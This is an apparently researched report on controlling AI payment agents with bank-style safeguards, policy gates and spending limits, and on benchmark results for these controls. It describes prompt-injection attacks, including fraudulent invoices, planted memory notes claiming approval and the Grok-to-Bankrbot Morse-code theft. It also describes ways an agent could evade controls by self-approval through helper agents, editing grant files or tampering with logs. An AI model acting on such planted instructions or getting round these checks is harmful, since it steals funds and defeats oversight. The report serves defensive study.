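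In February 2016, thieves from outside Bangladesh's central bank broke into its computers and used the credentials of authorised staff to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent 35 orders, totalling $951 million, over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The New York Fed carried out five, worth $101 million. Of this, $20 million went to Sri Lanka and came back after another bank queried a misspelled payee. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos.

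A record can't expose a false transaction if whoever made the transaction can also alter the record. Bangladesh Bank had a printer that recorded its SWIFT messages on paper, which should have alerted staff to transfers they hadn't made. But the printer got its information from computers the thieves controlled, and they had tampered with it. The New York Fed, which the thieves didn't control, saved the other $850 million by holding up the remaining orders.

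In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. By mistake, it also sent them nearly $894 million in principal, most of which Revlon didn't owe for another three years. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that Citibank's software, Flexcube, sent any payment out of the bank unless staff overrode the default setting.

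The transfer had to go through a maker who entered the payment, a checker who verified it, and an approver who gave it a final review, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*. BTW Media reports that all three believed selecting one field would keep the principal inside the bank, but the instructions called for selecting three fields. The software's final warning didn't show the total or mention that the principal would leave the bank.

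Extra reviewers help much less when they share a mistaken belief. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss an error 0.1% of the time. If they all misunderstand the same field, the second and third won't catch the errors that the first misses because of that misunderstanding.

Citibank noticed the mistake the next day, but some lenders refused to return more than $500 million, and a US court at first let them keep it. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) recounts that the ruling was later overturned.

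### What the controls depend on

Banks developed these controls for people. The controls depend on staff who fear punishment and work at human speed, on independent colleagues, and on evidence from outside the transaction. An AI agent does not fear punishment and is not limited to human speed. Whether the company has independent colleagues and outside evidence to check the agent's work depends on how it sets the agent up.

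Employees who steal risk dismissal and prosecution. In ACFE's cases, 68% of perpetrators lost their jobs. Victims referred 54% of cases to the police or other authorities, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. These risks didn't deter the perpetrators, and nobody knows how many other employees they did deter. Surprise audits work partly through fear, because staff who expect one may decide not to steal. An audit of an agent can find bad payments, but expecting an audit won't make the agent behave better. Fear does affect the people around the agent, such as an employee who thinks about misusing it or a manager whose name goes on the approval. The RGL250 relied on that fear when it let an anonymous clerk type the instructions and held two officers responsible.

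Slower controls, such as monthly reconciliation, have time to work because people usually commit fraud slowly. The typical fraud in ACFE's study ran for a year before anyone found it. Billing frauds, the closest category to false invoices, cost their victims a median of $6,400 a month. At that rate it would take about 26 years to empty the $2,000,000 account that the accounts-payable agent uses. A manipulated agent could take only minutes to prepare enough payments to empty it, long before a monthly reconciliation. Money is often not recovered after a fraud is found, and 56% of ACFE's victims recovered nothing. Controlling an agent therefore depends more on the limits and approvals that apply before a payment leaves.

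Independent colleagues help detect fraud as well as approve transactions. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Account reconciliation exposed 5% and automated monitoring 3%. Colleagues can notice things that never appear in the accounts. The most common warning sign, present in 39% of cases, was that the perpetrator was living beyond their means. A manipulated AI agent will not show this sign.

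A company can put an independent person in charge of approving an agent's payments. It is less clear whether a second agent would count as independent. In 1990, Sandhu disagreed with the argument that, once programs make the decisions, a single program might as well prepare, approve and issue a cheque. He thought companies should keep three programs, and that no one programmer should be able to modify all three. By that standard, two agents running on the same model are not independent, because the same developer trained both. If the agent preparing a payment accepts a misleading invoice, the agent approving it may well accept it too.

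The agent also can't go to the warehouse to check that the goods arrived. It has only the information its tools return, and a fraudster may have written some of it. A clerk at a desk often has the same problem, which is why Clark and Wilson wanted someone else to record the delivery. The company can still check the agent's payments against that delivery record, the original order and the bank's statement, provided the agent can't edit them.

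## How are these controls built around an agent's tools?

Developers build these controls into the policy gate, which checks each proposed action against a list that the agent can't edit. Most of the checks are simple comparisons, but it is harder to decide what to put on the list and which information the checks can rely on.

*AGATE* sets out its authorisation check in a nine-line algorithm. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has read an emailed invoice for $14,200 and proposes to pay it. The company's administrator, whom AGATE calls the operator, has already issued a grant for this supplier. The grant expires on Friday and lets the agent use the payment tool up to four times, for at most $20,000 per payment and $40,000 in total.

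### Matching the request to a grant

The proposal reaches the gate as a typed request, a fixed set of fields (such as payee, account number, amount and invoice reference) that each hold one kind of value. The gate can compare these fields with the grant without interpreting any prose. This comparison is much harder when an agent runs commands on a computer, so *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that accepts typed requests for that work too. The agent picks an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to work out what a command would do.

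AGATE's gate first checks whether the operator has banned the payment tool, since a ban overrides any grant. If not, it looks for a grant that matches the tool and the payee, has not expired and has uses left. It then checks the amount against both limits. The invoice is below the $20,000 limit per payment, but if the agent had already paid this supplier $30,000 under the grant, only $10,000 would remain and the grant wouldn't cover the invoice. The grant also doesn't cover a payment whose amount the gate can't read, such as when the agent uploads a file of payments instead of filling in the amount.

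When no grant covers a request, the algorithm checks whether the operator has permitted the tool in general. If so, it treats the request as authorised. If not, the gate usually asks for approval. With general permission for a payment tool, the algorithm as written would authorise a $90,000 payment that broke the grant's limits, and only a separate quota could stop it. A company should therefore never give a payment tool general permission.

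AGATE's check can also accept a request to pay several suppliers when only one of them matches the grant. Allowing one payee per call would avoid this. The totals apply to each grant separately, so 50 grants like this one would together authorise $2,000,000, the whole account.

### Checking where the account number came from

A payment can have the right supplier name and amount but a fraudster's account number. To catch this, the gate has to check where the agent got the number.

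When the agent opens an email or a file, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the text, along with the source. When the agent later proposes an action, AGATE looks for those pieces in the fields that affect the outcome and applies the operator's rules about which material may go where. For invoices, a sensible rule would accept the amount and the reference from an email but the account number only from the company's supplier register.

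A genuine invoice also contains the supplier's real account number, so a rule that blocked every number found in an email would block legitimate payments too. Suresh and Gao's AgentCap therefore rejects a protected value only if it comes solely from untrusted text. If the supplier register has the same number, the payment can go ahead.

An agent can also obscure where a value came from by copying it. Suppose a fraudulent invoice says "please use the account below", and the agent saves the number in its notes and reads it back later. The number now seems to come from the agent's own file. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that if a value first arrived as part of an instruction in outside text, finding it again in the agent's history shouldn't count as a reason to allow it, although the user can still authorise it directly. The rule wouldn't apply to an account number that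 merely appeared in a list of contacts. The system relies on a language model to spot the instructions, and it clears its records at the end of each task, so it could miss a number that the agent saved during one task and used in a later one.

Matching text is also fragile. In one of AGATE's tests, the gate blocked a request but let it through after the agent rewrote its parameters. Comparing the account number directly with the supplier register is safer, because any change to the number makes the comparison fail.

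### Approving one exact payment

If the invoice comes from a new supplier, no grant will cover the payment. AGATE's gate then holds the payment and asks for approval if someone is available. If the agent is running unattended, the gate denies the payment and keeps the request for the operator to review. The gate also asks for approval if the agent repeats an action on the same target within a session, even when the grant has uses left. This would catch many duplicate payments, but it would also hold up a second genuine invoice from the same supplier.

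After a manager approves the payment, the gate stores a digest of the request, a short code calculated from the tool's name and every value in the call. If the account number changes by one digit, the digest changes and the approval no longer applies. The codes from the banks' RGL250 devices protected payment instructions in a similar way.

Without the digest, an attacker could get approval for a harmless request and then swap in a harmful one. Jing found this flaw in the first version of the design, which checked the description of an action but not the file the agent was about to run, so an agent could get approval, change the file and then run it. A later version let the agent use the same approval twice. Jing fixed both problems by making each approval valid for one use of one exact file.

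*0x10 C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a chapter of a security standard from the non-profit OWASP, has the same two requirements and also requires the approval screen to show every detail of the action in full, including the recipient and the amount. Citibank's final warning would have failed this last requirement.

AGATE's default is looser, with each approval lasting 30 minutes and covering three uses of the same request. That may suit an agent that has to retry a failed file edit, but a company would not want one approval to cover paying the same invoice three times. The check for repeated actions should stop the second payment, but limiting payment approvals to one use would be safer.

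### Why a document can't grant permission

AGATE's gate accepts permission from only two sources. The operator can write a grant into the configuration, or the application that runs the agent can report that a person has approved a request. Nothing in the system turns the text of an email, a file or the agent's memory into a grant. An email stating that the finance director has approved a payment therefore doesn't authorise the payment, even if the model treats the statement as true.

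In one of AGATE's test scenarios, a planted note in the agent's memory file claims that the user has approved certain refunds indefinitely. A model that relies on the note will request the refunds. The gate will hold or deny them because there is no matching grant, unless the operator has permitted refunds in general.

The gate still relies on the application's reports. If an application doesn't report approvals directly, AGATE can infer one when a request that needed approval later runs successfully. If the application ran the request by mistake, the gate would record an approval that nobody gave.

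Operators can also turn off user approvals, so that only the operator's own grants count. This would help against an employee who asks the agent to pay a relative's company and then approves the payment. It does nothing in a one-person business, where the user and the operator are the same person.

### Making the payment and recording it

AGATE's gate deducts a use and $14,200 from the grant only after the request has passed every other check. Otherwise, failed requests could use up the grant. The deduction happens before the payment goes to the bank, which should prevent a second request from drawing on the same allowance while the bank processes the first. However, the agent loses the use even if the bank rejects the payment.

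*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) handles this step more carefully by reserving a use before sending the request. The system deducts the use if the payment succeeds and gives it back if the payment definitely failed. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until someone finds out what happened. This suits payments better, because an agent that wrongly assumes a payment failed may pay twice.

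The last step is the log entry. AGATE records the request, the rule and grant behind the decision, and any matches with text the agent had read. It records the outcome separately, since permission to pay doesn't prove that the payment went through. AgentCap creates the log entry in the same step as the decision and includes the entry's number in the permission it issues, so an auditor can trace a payment back to the decision that allowed it.

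Logs can fail for ordinary reasons. Jing's log lost nearly 10% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, until Jing added a lock that let only one process write at a time.

### AgentCap: a signed permission for each action

AGATE looks up permissions in a ledger. Suresh and Gao's AgentCap instead issues a digitally signed token for each action it allows. Security engineers use the term "capability" for a permission that covers a specific action and that nobody can forge. Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, a separate key for each file, was an early example.

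The token names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the stated purpose, and it expires quickly. A separate gateway in front of the tool checks the signature and confirms that the token matches the call. The agent can't write its own token because it doesn't have the signing key.

AgentCap checks seven conditions before it issues a token. The agent must not be locked out, the tool must be in the catalogue, protected values must come from an acceptable source, and the rule must list the stated purpose. The agent must also have a high enough trust score and already hold any permissions the rule requires. Finally, the new token must not complete a forbidden combination, such as permission to read customer records and to send messages outside the company.

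In the sample rule for a bank transfer, the token lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already hold permission to look up the balance, and the recipient can't come solely from untrusted text. But the rule doesn't limit the amount, and the policy language has no field for a maximum, so a company paying invoices would need another control to cap payments.

The trust score could also block legitimate payments. It runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.8, the minimum for a transfer under the sample rule. Each denial cuts it by 30%, so even an agent with a perfect score would drop to 0.7 after one denial and could no longer get a transfer token. An agent that started at 0.8 would fall to 0.56 and need 79 normal actions to recover. With these settings, a fraudster whose fake invoice triggered one denial would get no money but could stop the company from paying its suppliers for a while.

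### ToolFence: rules plus a model's judgement

Someone has to write the rules for AGATE and AgentCap in advance. In ToolFence, Li and colleagues have a language model write them for each task. The model receives only the user's request and vetted descriptions of the tools, and it writes the rules before the agent reads any emails or files, so planted instructions can't influence it. A program without a language model then checks every tool call against the rules.

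In one example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and the model writes a permission for one payment of that amount to that recipient. A planted instruction then gets the agent to propose sending $100 to Mallory. The tool and amount match the permission, but the recipient doesn't, so the program denies the payment.

A manager who writes "deal with this morning's invoices" hasn't named a recipient or an amount. ToolFence can handle this by requiring each value to come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool. The amount could come from the invoice and the account number from the supplier register. The model chooses these sources, and if it let both values come from the invoice, a fraudulent invoice would satisfy the rule.

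The first set of rules may also leave out a step that the agent turns out to need. ToolFence then has another model review the step. This model sees the user's request, the tool and the kind of source each value would come from, but not the values themselves. If it approves the step, the agent proposes the action again and the program checks it as usual.

This makes ToolFence more flexible than AGATE, which would have to ask a person, but a model's mistake can also grant a permission. Li and colleagues found that the reviewer can approve overly broad permissions when an attacker spreads instructions across several records to make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task. A company could let the reviewer add permissions to read files while keeping payments under fixed rules.

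### The bank's controls in software

The table matches each bank control to its software form and lists what the agent must not be able to reach.

| Bank control | Software form | Must be beyond the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Set procedures for changing the accounts | Typed requests for a fixed list of operations | Bank credentials and the code behind the tools |
| Limit on a single payment | Maximum amount per call in a grant | Policy, including all grants |
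| Cumulative limit | Maximum total in a grant | Policy and the gate's running total |
| Maker-checker | Approval that fits one exact request | Approval channel |
| Segregation of duties | Separate agents with different permissions | Other agents' credentials and the power to issue grants |
| Reconciliation | Comparison of the log with the bank's statement | Log and statement |
| Compulsory leave | Grants that expire (a weak equivalent) | Expiry dates |

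Compulsory leave does not apply well to AI agents because it works by putting a different person in the job. When an agent's authorisation expires and the company renews it, the same model continues the work.

An agent that can edit the policy can raise its own limits. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system from Amazon, keeps each agent's grants where only a person or the agent's parent (the agent that created it) can write. The exception is when a person gives an agent an unrestricted command line. The agent can then edit its own grant file with a single command, and the only safeguard is a review of that command. Jing also stores digests of the gate and the policy where the agent can't write, so that anyone can detect a change.

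The bank password needs the same protection, because an agent that knows it can log in and pay without going through the gate. The program behind the gate should hold the password and use it only for requests that pass.

The approval channel is easier to overlook. If the agent controls a browser in which the manager is logged in, it could click "approve" on its own payments. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents an arrangement in which a separate approval application holds the credentials that release a paused task, and the reviewer works only through that application. The agent must not have access to the approval application either.

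The log also has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. Otherwise a manipulated agent could cover up its actions, as the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank did by tampering with the printer that recorded its transfers.

AGATE works with three programs for running agents, but the version tested with one of them, OpenCode, could only record the agent's actions, not block them.

### Dividing the work between agents

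A company can also split the payment process between two agents, so that one prepares payments and the other approves them. For this to count as segregation of duties, each agent needs its own credentials, and neither should be able to do the other's job.

Eisenach and colleagues describe such a split for software. One agent writes and compiles a program but can't run it, and another can run the exact version it receives but can't change it. If a planted instruction takes over the first agent, the harmful program can't run until the second agent receives it. If one takes over the second agent, that agent can still run only the program it was given. In accounts payable, the preparing agent could create a payment but not release it, and the approving agent could release or reject it but not edit it.

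AgentCap's forbidden combinations offer weaker separation. They can stop one agent from holding permission to add a payee and permission to pay at the same time. But the tokens expire, after 30 seconds in the sample rule. If expired tokens no longer count, the agent could add a payee, wait, and then ask for permission to pay it. Nash and Poland's list of who has done which step on each invoice would prevent this, because it doesn't expire.

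The two agents also need separate inputs. If the approving agent sees only the preparing agent's summary, an attacker who fools the preparing agent also controls what the approving agent reads. The approving agent should get the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's account number directly from the company's systems.

It may still need information from the invoice. Eisenach and colleagues suggest having a third agent, with no permissions, read the untrusted document and answer from a fixed list. In their example, the reader reads a bug report and can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". CaMeL, an earlier system, separates its models in a similar way. A planted instruction can make the reader give the wrong answer, but it can't reach the other agents. An invoice reader would also have to report an amount, so an attacker could still influence that number.

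Even then, the preparing agent might get its own payment approved through another agent. Jing cites a warning from the risk company Kovrr that segregation of duties works for people because they can't approve their own requests, but agents can, by going through each other. For example, the preparing agent might create a helper and tell it to approve the payment. L3M and AgentCap both prevent this by never letting an agent pass on more authority than it has, so an agent that can't release payments can't create one that can.

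The preparing agent could instead try to persuade the existing approver, whose authority is real. L3M makes this harder by blocking messages between agents with the same parent unless a grant allows them, although the parent could still pass a message along. The gate can also track which agent started each request and which agents work for it, and refuse approvals from any of them. It is unclear how well this would work, because Jing's tests left out agents that cooperate to get around the controls.

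## In tests, how much harm do the controls stop and how much ordinary work do they block?

In tests, controls outside the model stop most attacks, and sometimes all of them. The amount of ordinary work they block varies much more. Some agents finished about as many legitimate tasks with the controls as without them, while others finished fewer than half as many.

The harm a control stops and the ordinary work it blocks have to be judged together, because a control that denied every action would stop every attack but also block all ordinary work. Researchers also tend to write the rules, the attacks or both for the system they are testing, which can make a control look better than it is.

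### A gate, four roles and a sandbox

Jing put four separate roles between an agent and the computer it runs on. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate allows or blocks it, an executor carries out the allowed actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

The test has 313 cases. Of these, 54 are ordinary work and 74 are openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files. Another 122 disguise a dangerous operation so that the gate's rules might not recognise it. In 31 cases the agent misuses an approval, for example by changing a file after someone has approved it. The last 32 break part of the control system to check that it then denies actions.

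Jing compared eight versions of the system, starting with an unchecked agent. The main results come from 117 of the 122 disguised operations, because the other five could never have run on any computer.

| Version | Disguised operations let through | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that compares the command's text with a list of rules | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full system with four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
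| Full system plus a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

A sandbox limits which files a program can change. The operating system enforces the limit, so it blocks any change outside the sandbox however the agent words the command. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else.

The full system stopped only 15 more attacks than the simple gate, and the two differ in several ways besides the division into roles. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence for segregation of duties, even though that is its subject. Most of the protection came from a list of rules and a sandbox, which a company could use without dividing any duties. For an accounts-payable agent, the closest thing to a sandbox would be a bank restriction that blocks any transfer to an account outside a registered list.

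When the executor checked a file again just before running it, the share of misused approvals that the system blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%.

The 7.7% also leaves out the openly dangerous operations. Even with the sandbox, the system let through 17 of the 74 dangerous operations (23.0%) on this measure. Some of these may be operations that the gate flagged for approval. Jing counted all of those as permitted, on the pessimistic assumption that a manipulated agent might approve its own requests.

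### What actually ran

Most of these figures count decisions to permit or block operations, not the resulting damage. Jing assumed that any operation a version of the system permitted would have worked. The sandbox results come from a simplified model of what the sandbox would block.

Jing then ran 94 of the disguised operations against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6%. The close match with the predicted 7.7% is partly luck. The simplified model had also predicted that five of the 94 would take effect, but none of them were among the five that did.

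In a second, more convincing experiment, Jing ran 88 operations with the real sandbox on and again with it off. With it off, 45 operations that it had stopped went through, and none that it had allowed were stopped. The sandbox clearly works, but the exact rate at which attacks get past it is uncertain.

The simplified model also overstated how much ordinary work the controls block. It denied 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks (20.4%), but a review found that five of the 11 only read files, which the real sandbox would have allowed. That left six false denials, or 11.1%, though with only 54 tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. An accounts-payable gate with an 11.1% false denial rate would wrongly block about 22 invoices a month at a company that handles 200.

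The policy gate denied none of the ordinary tasks. All six false denials came from the sandbox, which blocked folders where the gate permitted work. Giving both the same folder permissions might remove most of these denials with little loss of security.

### Telling a model to ask first

Jing tested whether it would be enough to instruct the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each received this instruction and judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations.

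The models did even worse on the disguised ones. Judged by the majority of each model's five answers, GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59, DeepSeek's model 56 and Opus 5 53. The full system with the sandbox permitted 9 of 117.

The models were tested on 150 cases with five attempts at each, while the control system was tested on all 313 with one attempt at each. The measured gap is therefore imprecise, but it is probably too large to be explained by the choice of cases alone.

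The scoring matters more, because Jing again counted a request for approval as permission. A model that followed the instruction and asked before deleting a protected file was scored as if it had deleted it. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything, but it asked for approval in about a third of its answers, and a person reviewing those requests would have stopped some of the operations. The 78.1% is therefore closer to how often models fail to refuse than to how much damage they would do under supervision. Jing scored the control system by the same rule, so the comparison is fair at least in that respect.

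The models carried out a larger share of ordinary tasks than the control system did. Opus 5 failed to carry out one of 30 and the other two models carried out all of them, while the control system failed on six of 54. But Opus 5 asked for approval in 28% of its answers on ordinary tasks, and DeepSeek's model in 63%, and handling those requests would take someone a lot of time. The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same case agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

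### Denials during harmless file work

*AGATE* collects 153 attack records, but these don't show how many attacks the gate stops. Each record describes an attack that an agent either carried out or refused, often with no gate present. The selection also favours attacks that work. One part of the collection contains only the 14 candidates, out of 20 tried, that succeeded on at least one platform.

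With no gate, agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the material made its purpose fairly plain, and in 23 of 52 when the material looked like routine work. They refused outright in 52% of the first set of runs and 17% of the second. The two sets used different scenarios, so the wording may not account for the whole difference, but the difference is what one would expect if models mainly refuse things that look harmful.

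The closest thing to a measure of protection comes from 12 scenarios involving business tools such as refunds and messaging. On a platform where the gate could only record actions, the agent made the call that the researchers were watching for in all 12. On a platform where the gate could block actions, the agent made that call in only two, and one of those was a legitimate message. The platforms also differ in other ways, so the gate may not explain the whole difference.

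The researchers also gave the agent 11 harmless file-processing jobs, and the gate denied at least one action in six of them. Of the eight denials, five stopped the agent from reusing text it had good reason to reuse, two came from confusing files by name, and one correctly applied a rule the operator had set. Nobody measured how many jobs failed as a result, and an agent can sometimes finish a job another way, so six in 11 is not comparable with Jing's 11.1%.

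Much office work involves reusing text, so a gate that treats copied text as suspicious will keep blocking legitimate work. More precise checks can prevent some of these errors. An earlier version of the gate caused four false denials by also checking the agent's descriptions of its actions, which repeated text the agent had just read. Checking only the fields that affect the outcome removed all four.

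### Progent and CaMeL on a shared test

Researchers can compare controls more fairly when they use the same tasks and attacks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a simulated workplace for this, with 97 ordinary tasks across office software, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. An attacker might want the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account instead. Combining tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases, or 949 in a later version. A program then checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

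Progent and CaMeL are among the controls researchers most often run on this test. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an arrangement like ToolFence's, in which a language model writes rules for each task and an ordinary program checks every call against them. The language model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. Changes that narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, but those that widen them need approval, so a planted instruction can't add a permission unnoticed. In the original tests, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of rule changes needed approval.

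CaMeL, which shares some authors with AgentDojo, is stricter. As Li and colleagues describe it, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model handles the untrusted material. A planted instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan. The plan is a program, and the software that runs it tracks where each value came from.

Several teams reran these systems in 2026. The table gives the attack success rate, then the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

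| Test | No controls | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% / 82.7% | 11.5% / 78.2% | 0.2% / 38.0% |
| Hempel and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% / 87.0% | 5.4% / 82.1% | 0.4% / 40.4% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | 21.2% / 66.3% | – | 0% / 43.1% |
| *SecureClaw* | – | 3.8% / 60.8% | 0% / 29.9% |

The first two rows come from Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, and the last from *SecureClaw* (2026). All three teams tested a rival system of their own, so they had little reason to get the best results from Progent or CaMeL. Still, they agree that with CaMeL almost no attacks succeed and the agent finishes fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the agent also takes about 13 times as long with CaMeL as it does unprotected.

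Progent's results vary more, partly because they depend on who writes the rules. Suresh and Gao found that rules written by Progent's language model often allowed only the values the model had anticipated from the request, and so blocked legitimate calls. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in a comparison where people wrote Progent's rules by hand. The results also depend on the tasks. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks and scored 69.2% for usefulness on one set of tests, compared with 88.4% and 93.7% on another.

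With GPT-5.4, Suresh and Gao's own system, AgentCap, cut attack success from 33.2% to zero, but the agent completed 7.2 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded, some of them through gaps in the rules, such as values that nobody had marked as needing protection. Those gaps were presumably still there in the GPT-5.4 test, so the zero is partly due to the model.

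*Bounded Agents* took the model's behaviour out of the test by feeding the attacker's tool calls straight to the controls, as if the model had been completely fooled. None of the attempts to send data out succeeded. This is good evidence that authorisation controls can work without refusal, at least against the calls that the benchmark specifies. An attacker who knew the rules might choose different calls.

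### What protects and what gets in the way

Li and colleagues removed parts of their system, ToolFence, one at a time to see what each contributed. They used a different benchmark and attacked the agent while it worked. When they stopped checking values such as the recipient of a payment, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, and the share of tasks completed barely rose. When they stopped the system from granting extra permissions partway through a task, the attack success rate barely changed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

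In that test, then, checking values provided much of the protection, and denying steps that nobody had foreseen caused much of the lost work.

Hempel and colleagues' system holds an action when its rules can't settle whether the action is acceptable and, where possible, lets the agent continue as though it had gone through. A separate model decides whether to allow the action before anything becomes permanent, when there is more evidence of what the agent is doing. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 2.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same share as with no controls. When the researchers denied every uncertain action instead, task completion halved to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security.

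Human approval can recover some of the lost work too. In *Bounded Agents*, completed work fell by 13.9 percentage points when the controls denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave approval. A real company might recover less, because real approvers aren't always available.

Controls block much more ordinary work when the agent can't tell at the start what a job will involve. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Hempel and colleagues report that an unprotected agent completed 53.3% of the tasks and one using Progent completed 6.7%. An agent using their own system completed 51.7%, but only 37.1% when the tasks also contained attacks, because later steps often depended on an action that the system was still holding. A company should expect controls to interfere more with an open-ended job, such as sorting out a supplier's complaint, than with a predictable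 one, such as paying a named bill.

### How much depends on the attacks

AgentDojo's usual attack is a fixed piece of text, and Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to them. One filter, which tries to spot planted instructions before the agent reads them, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones.

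Progent and CaMeL, which check actions instead of wording, held up better. With GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time with no defence. Hempel and colleagues' system let through 8.8% of attacks. Its failures came on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewing model treated the attacker's text in that document as the user's wishes.

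A control can also look effective because the model resists the attack by itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for the fixed attack only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so even a useless control would have scored well with that model. None of these AgentDojo tests used the strongest models of late 2026. With some of those models, a control may have few successful attacks to stop unless researchers write better ones.

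The fixed attack succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. It worked against an undefended GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time when a document, rather than the user, specified the task, compared with 43% to 64% for more specific requests. Progent kept the rate to 11% or less for every kind of request. Ma and colleagues explain that for many of the vague requests, Progent let the agent read data but not change anything, which blocks the attack but often keeps the agent from finishing the task.

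Rule writers can also have an advantage in tests because they know the tasks in advance. Suresh and Gao wrote their rules from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, and didn't change them after seeing the results. They wrote no rules to catch particular attacks, but they knew every job the agent would have to do. A finance department writing rules in January doesn't know what its suppliers will ask for in June, so it should probably expect more false denials than occurred in the benchmark.

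Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on several benchmarks, and the results varied widely. With Qwen3-max as the agent, no attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, but 29.4% did on a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, compared with 76.3% without controls.

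## Can limits put a ceiling on what a manipulated agent can lose?

Limits can cap the loss if the harm is financial and the limits apply to the total as well as to each payment. With a $20,000 daily cap and an effective weekly check, an attacker who had taken over the accounts-payable agent could steal at most $140,000 of the $2,000,000 in its account. If the company ran five agents and counted each one's payments separately, an attacker who had taken over all five could steal five times as much.

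A limit works the same way whether an attack or a mistake causes the loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes one of each. An attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a message in Morse code and pass the instruction in it to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot then sent the attacker about $150,000 in tokens. In the other case, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent, apparently by mistake, sent all its tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. A $5,000 cap on each transfer could have stopped both.

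### Working out the ceiling

Suppose the company lets the agent make up to 40 payments a day, of up to $5,000 each, without approval. A person would have to approve the $14,200 invoice from earlier examples, so the ceiling covers only what the agent can pay by itself. A manipulated agent could send $200,000 a day. If the company checks its payments once a week, it could lose $1,400,000 before anyone notices.

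Now add a daily cap of $20,000. The gate blocks any payment that would take the day's total above that amount, so the most the agent can lose in a week falls to $140,000. In general:

loss ceiling = *k* × *T* × min(*c* × *n*, *D*)

Here *c* is the cap per payment, *n* is the number of payments allowed per day, *D* is the daily cap, *T* is the number of days until someone detects the fraud and stops the agent, and *k* is the number of agents with separate counters. The agent can lose the smaller of *c* × *n* and *D* each day. The loss also can't exceed the account balance.

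| Limits | Most the company can lose in a day | Most it can lose in a week |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per payment, 40 payments a day | $200,000 | $1,400,000 |
| The same, with a $20,000 daily cap | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Five sub-agents, each with its own $20,000 cap | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Five sub-agents sharing one $20,000 cap | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| $2,000 daily cap on new payees | $2,000 | $14,000, for fraud that needs a new payee |

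The main agent can pass some of its work to helpers called sub-agents. If each sub-agent has its own counter, each can spend the full daily cap. AGATE's limits have the same weakness because they apply to each grant separately. A shared counter brings *k* back to 1.

The cap on new payees covers the total paid to all of them, so an attacker gains nothing by using several bank accounts. It doesn't cover existing suppliers, so one who sends inflated invoices could still take up to $140,000. The company also has to decide how long a payee counts as new. If a payee stopped being new after its first payment, an attacker could have the agent send $1 and then take the rest under the ordinary cap. It would be safer to treat a payee as new until someone has verified the account, and to treat an existing supplier as a new payee if its account number changes.

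*T* is the least certain number in the formula. The weekly check can catch payments to fake suppliers only if it compares them with orders and deliveries as well as the bank statement. If a fraud went unnoticed for a year, like the typical one in ACFE's study, even the cap on new payees would allow a loss of $730,000. At $20,000 a day, a manipulated agent would empty the account in 100 days.

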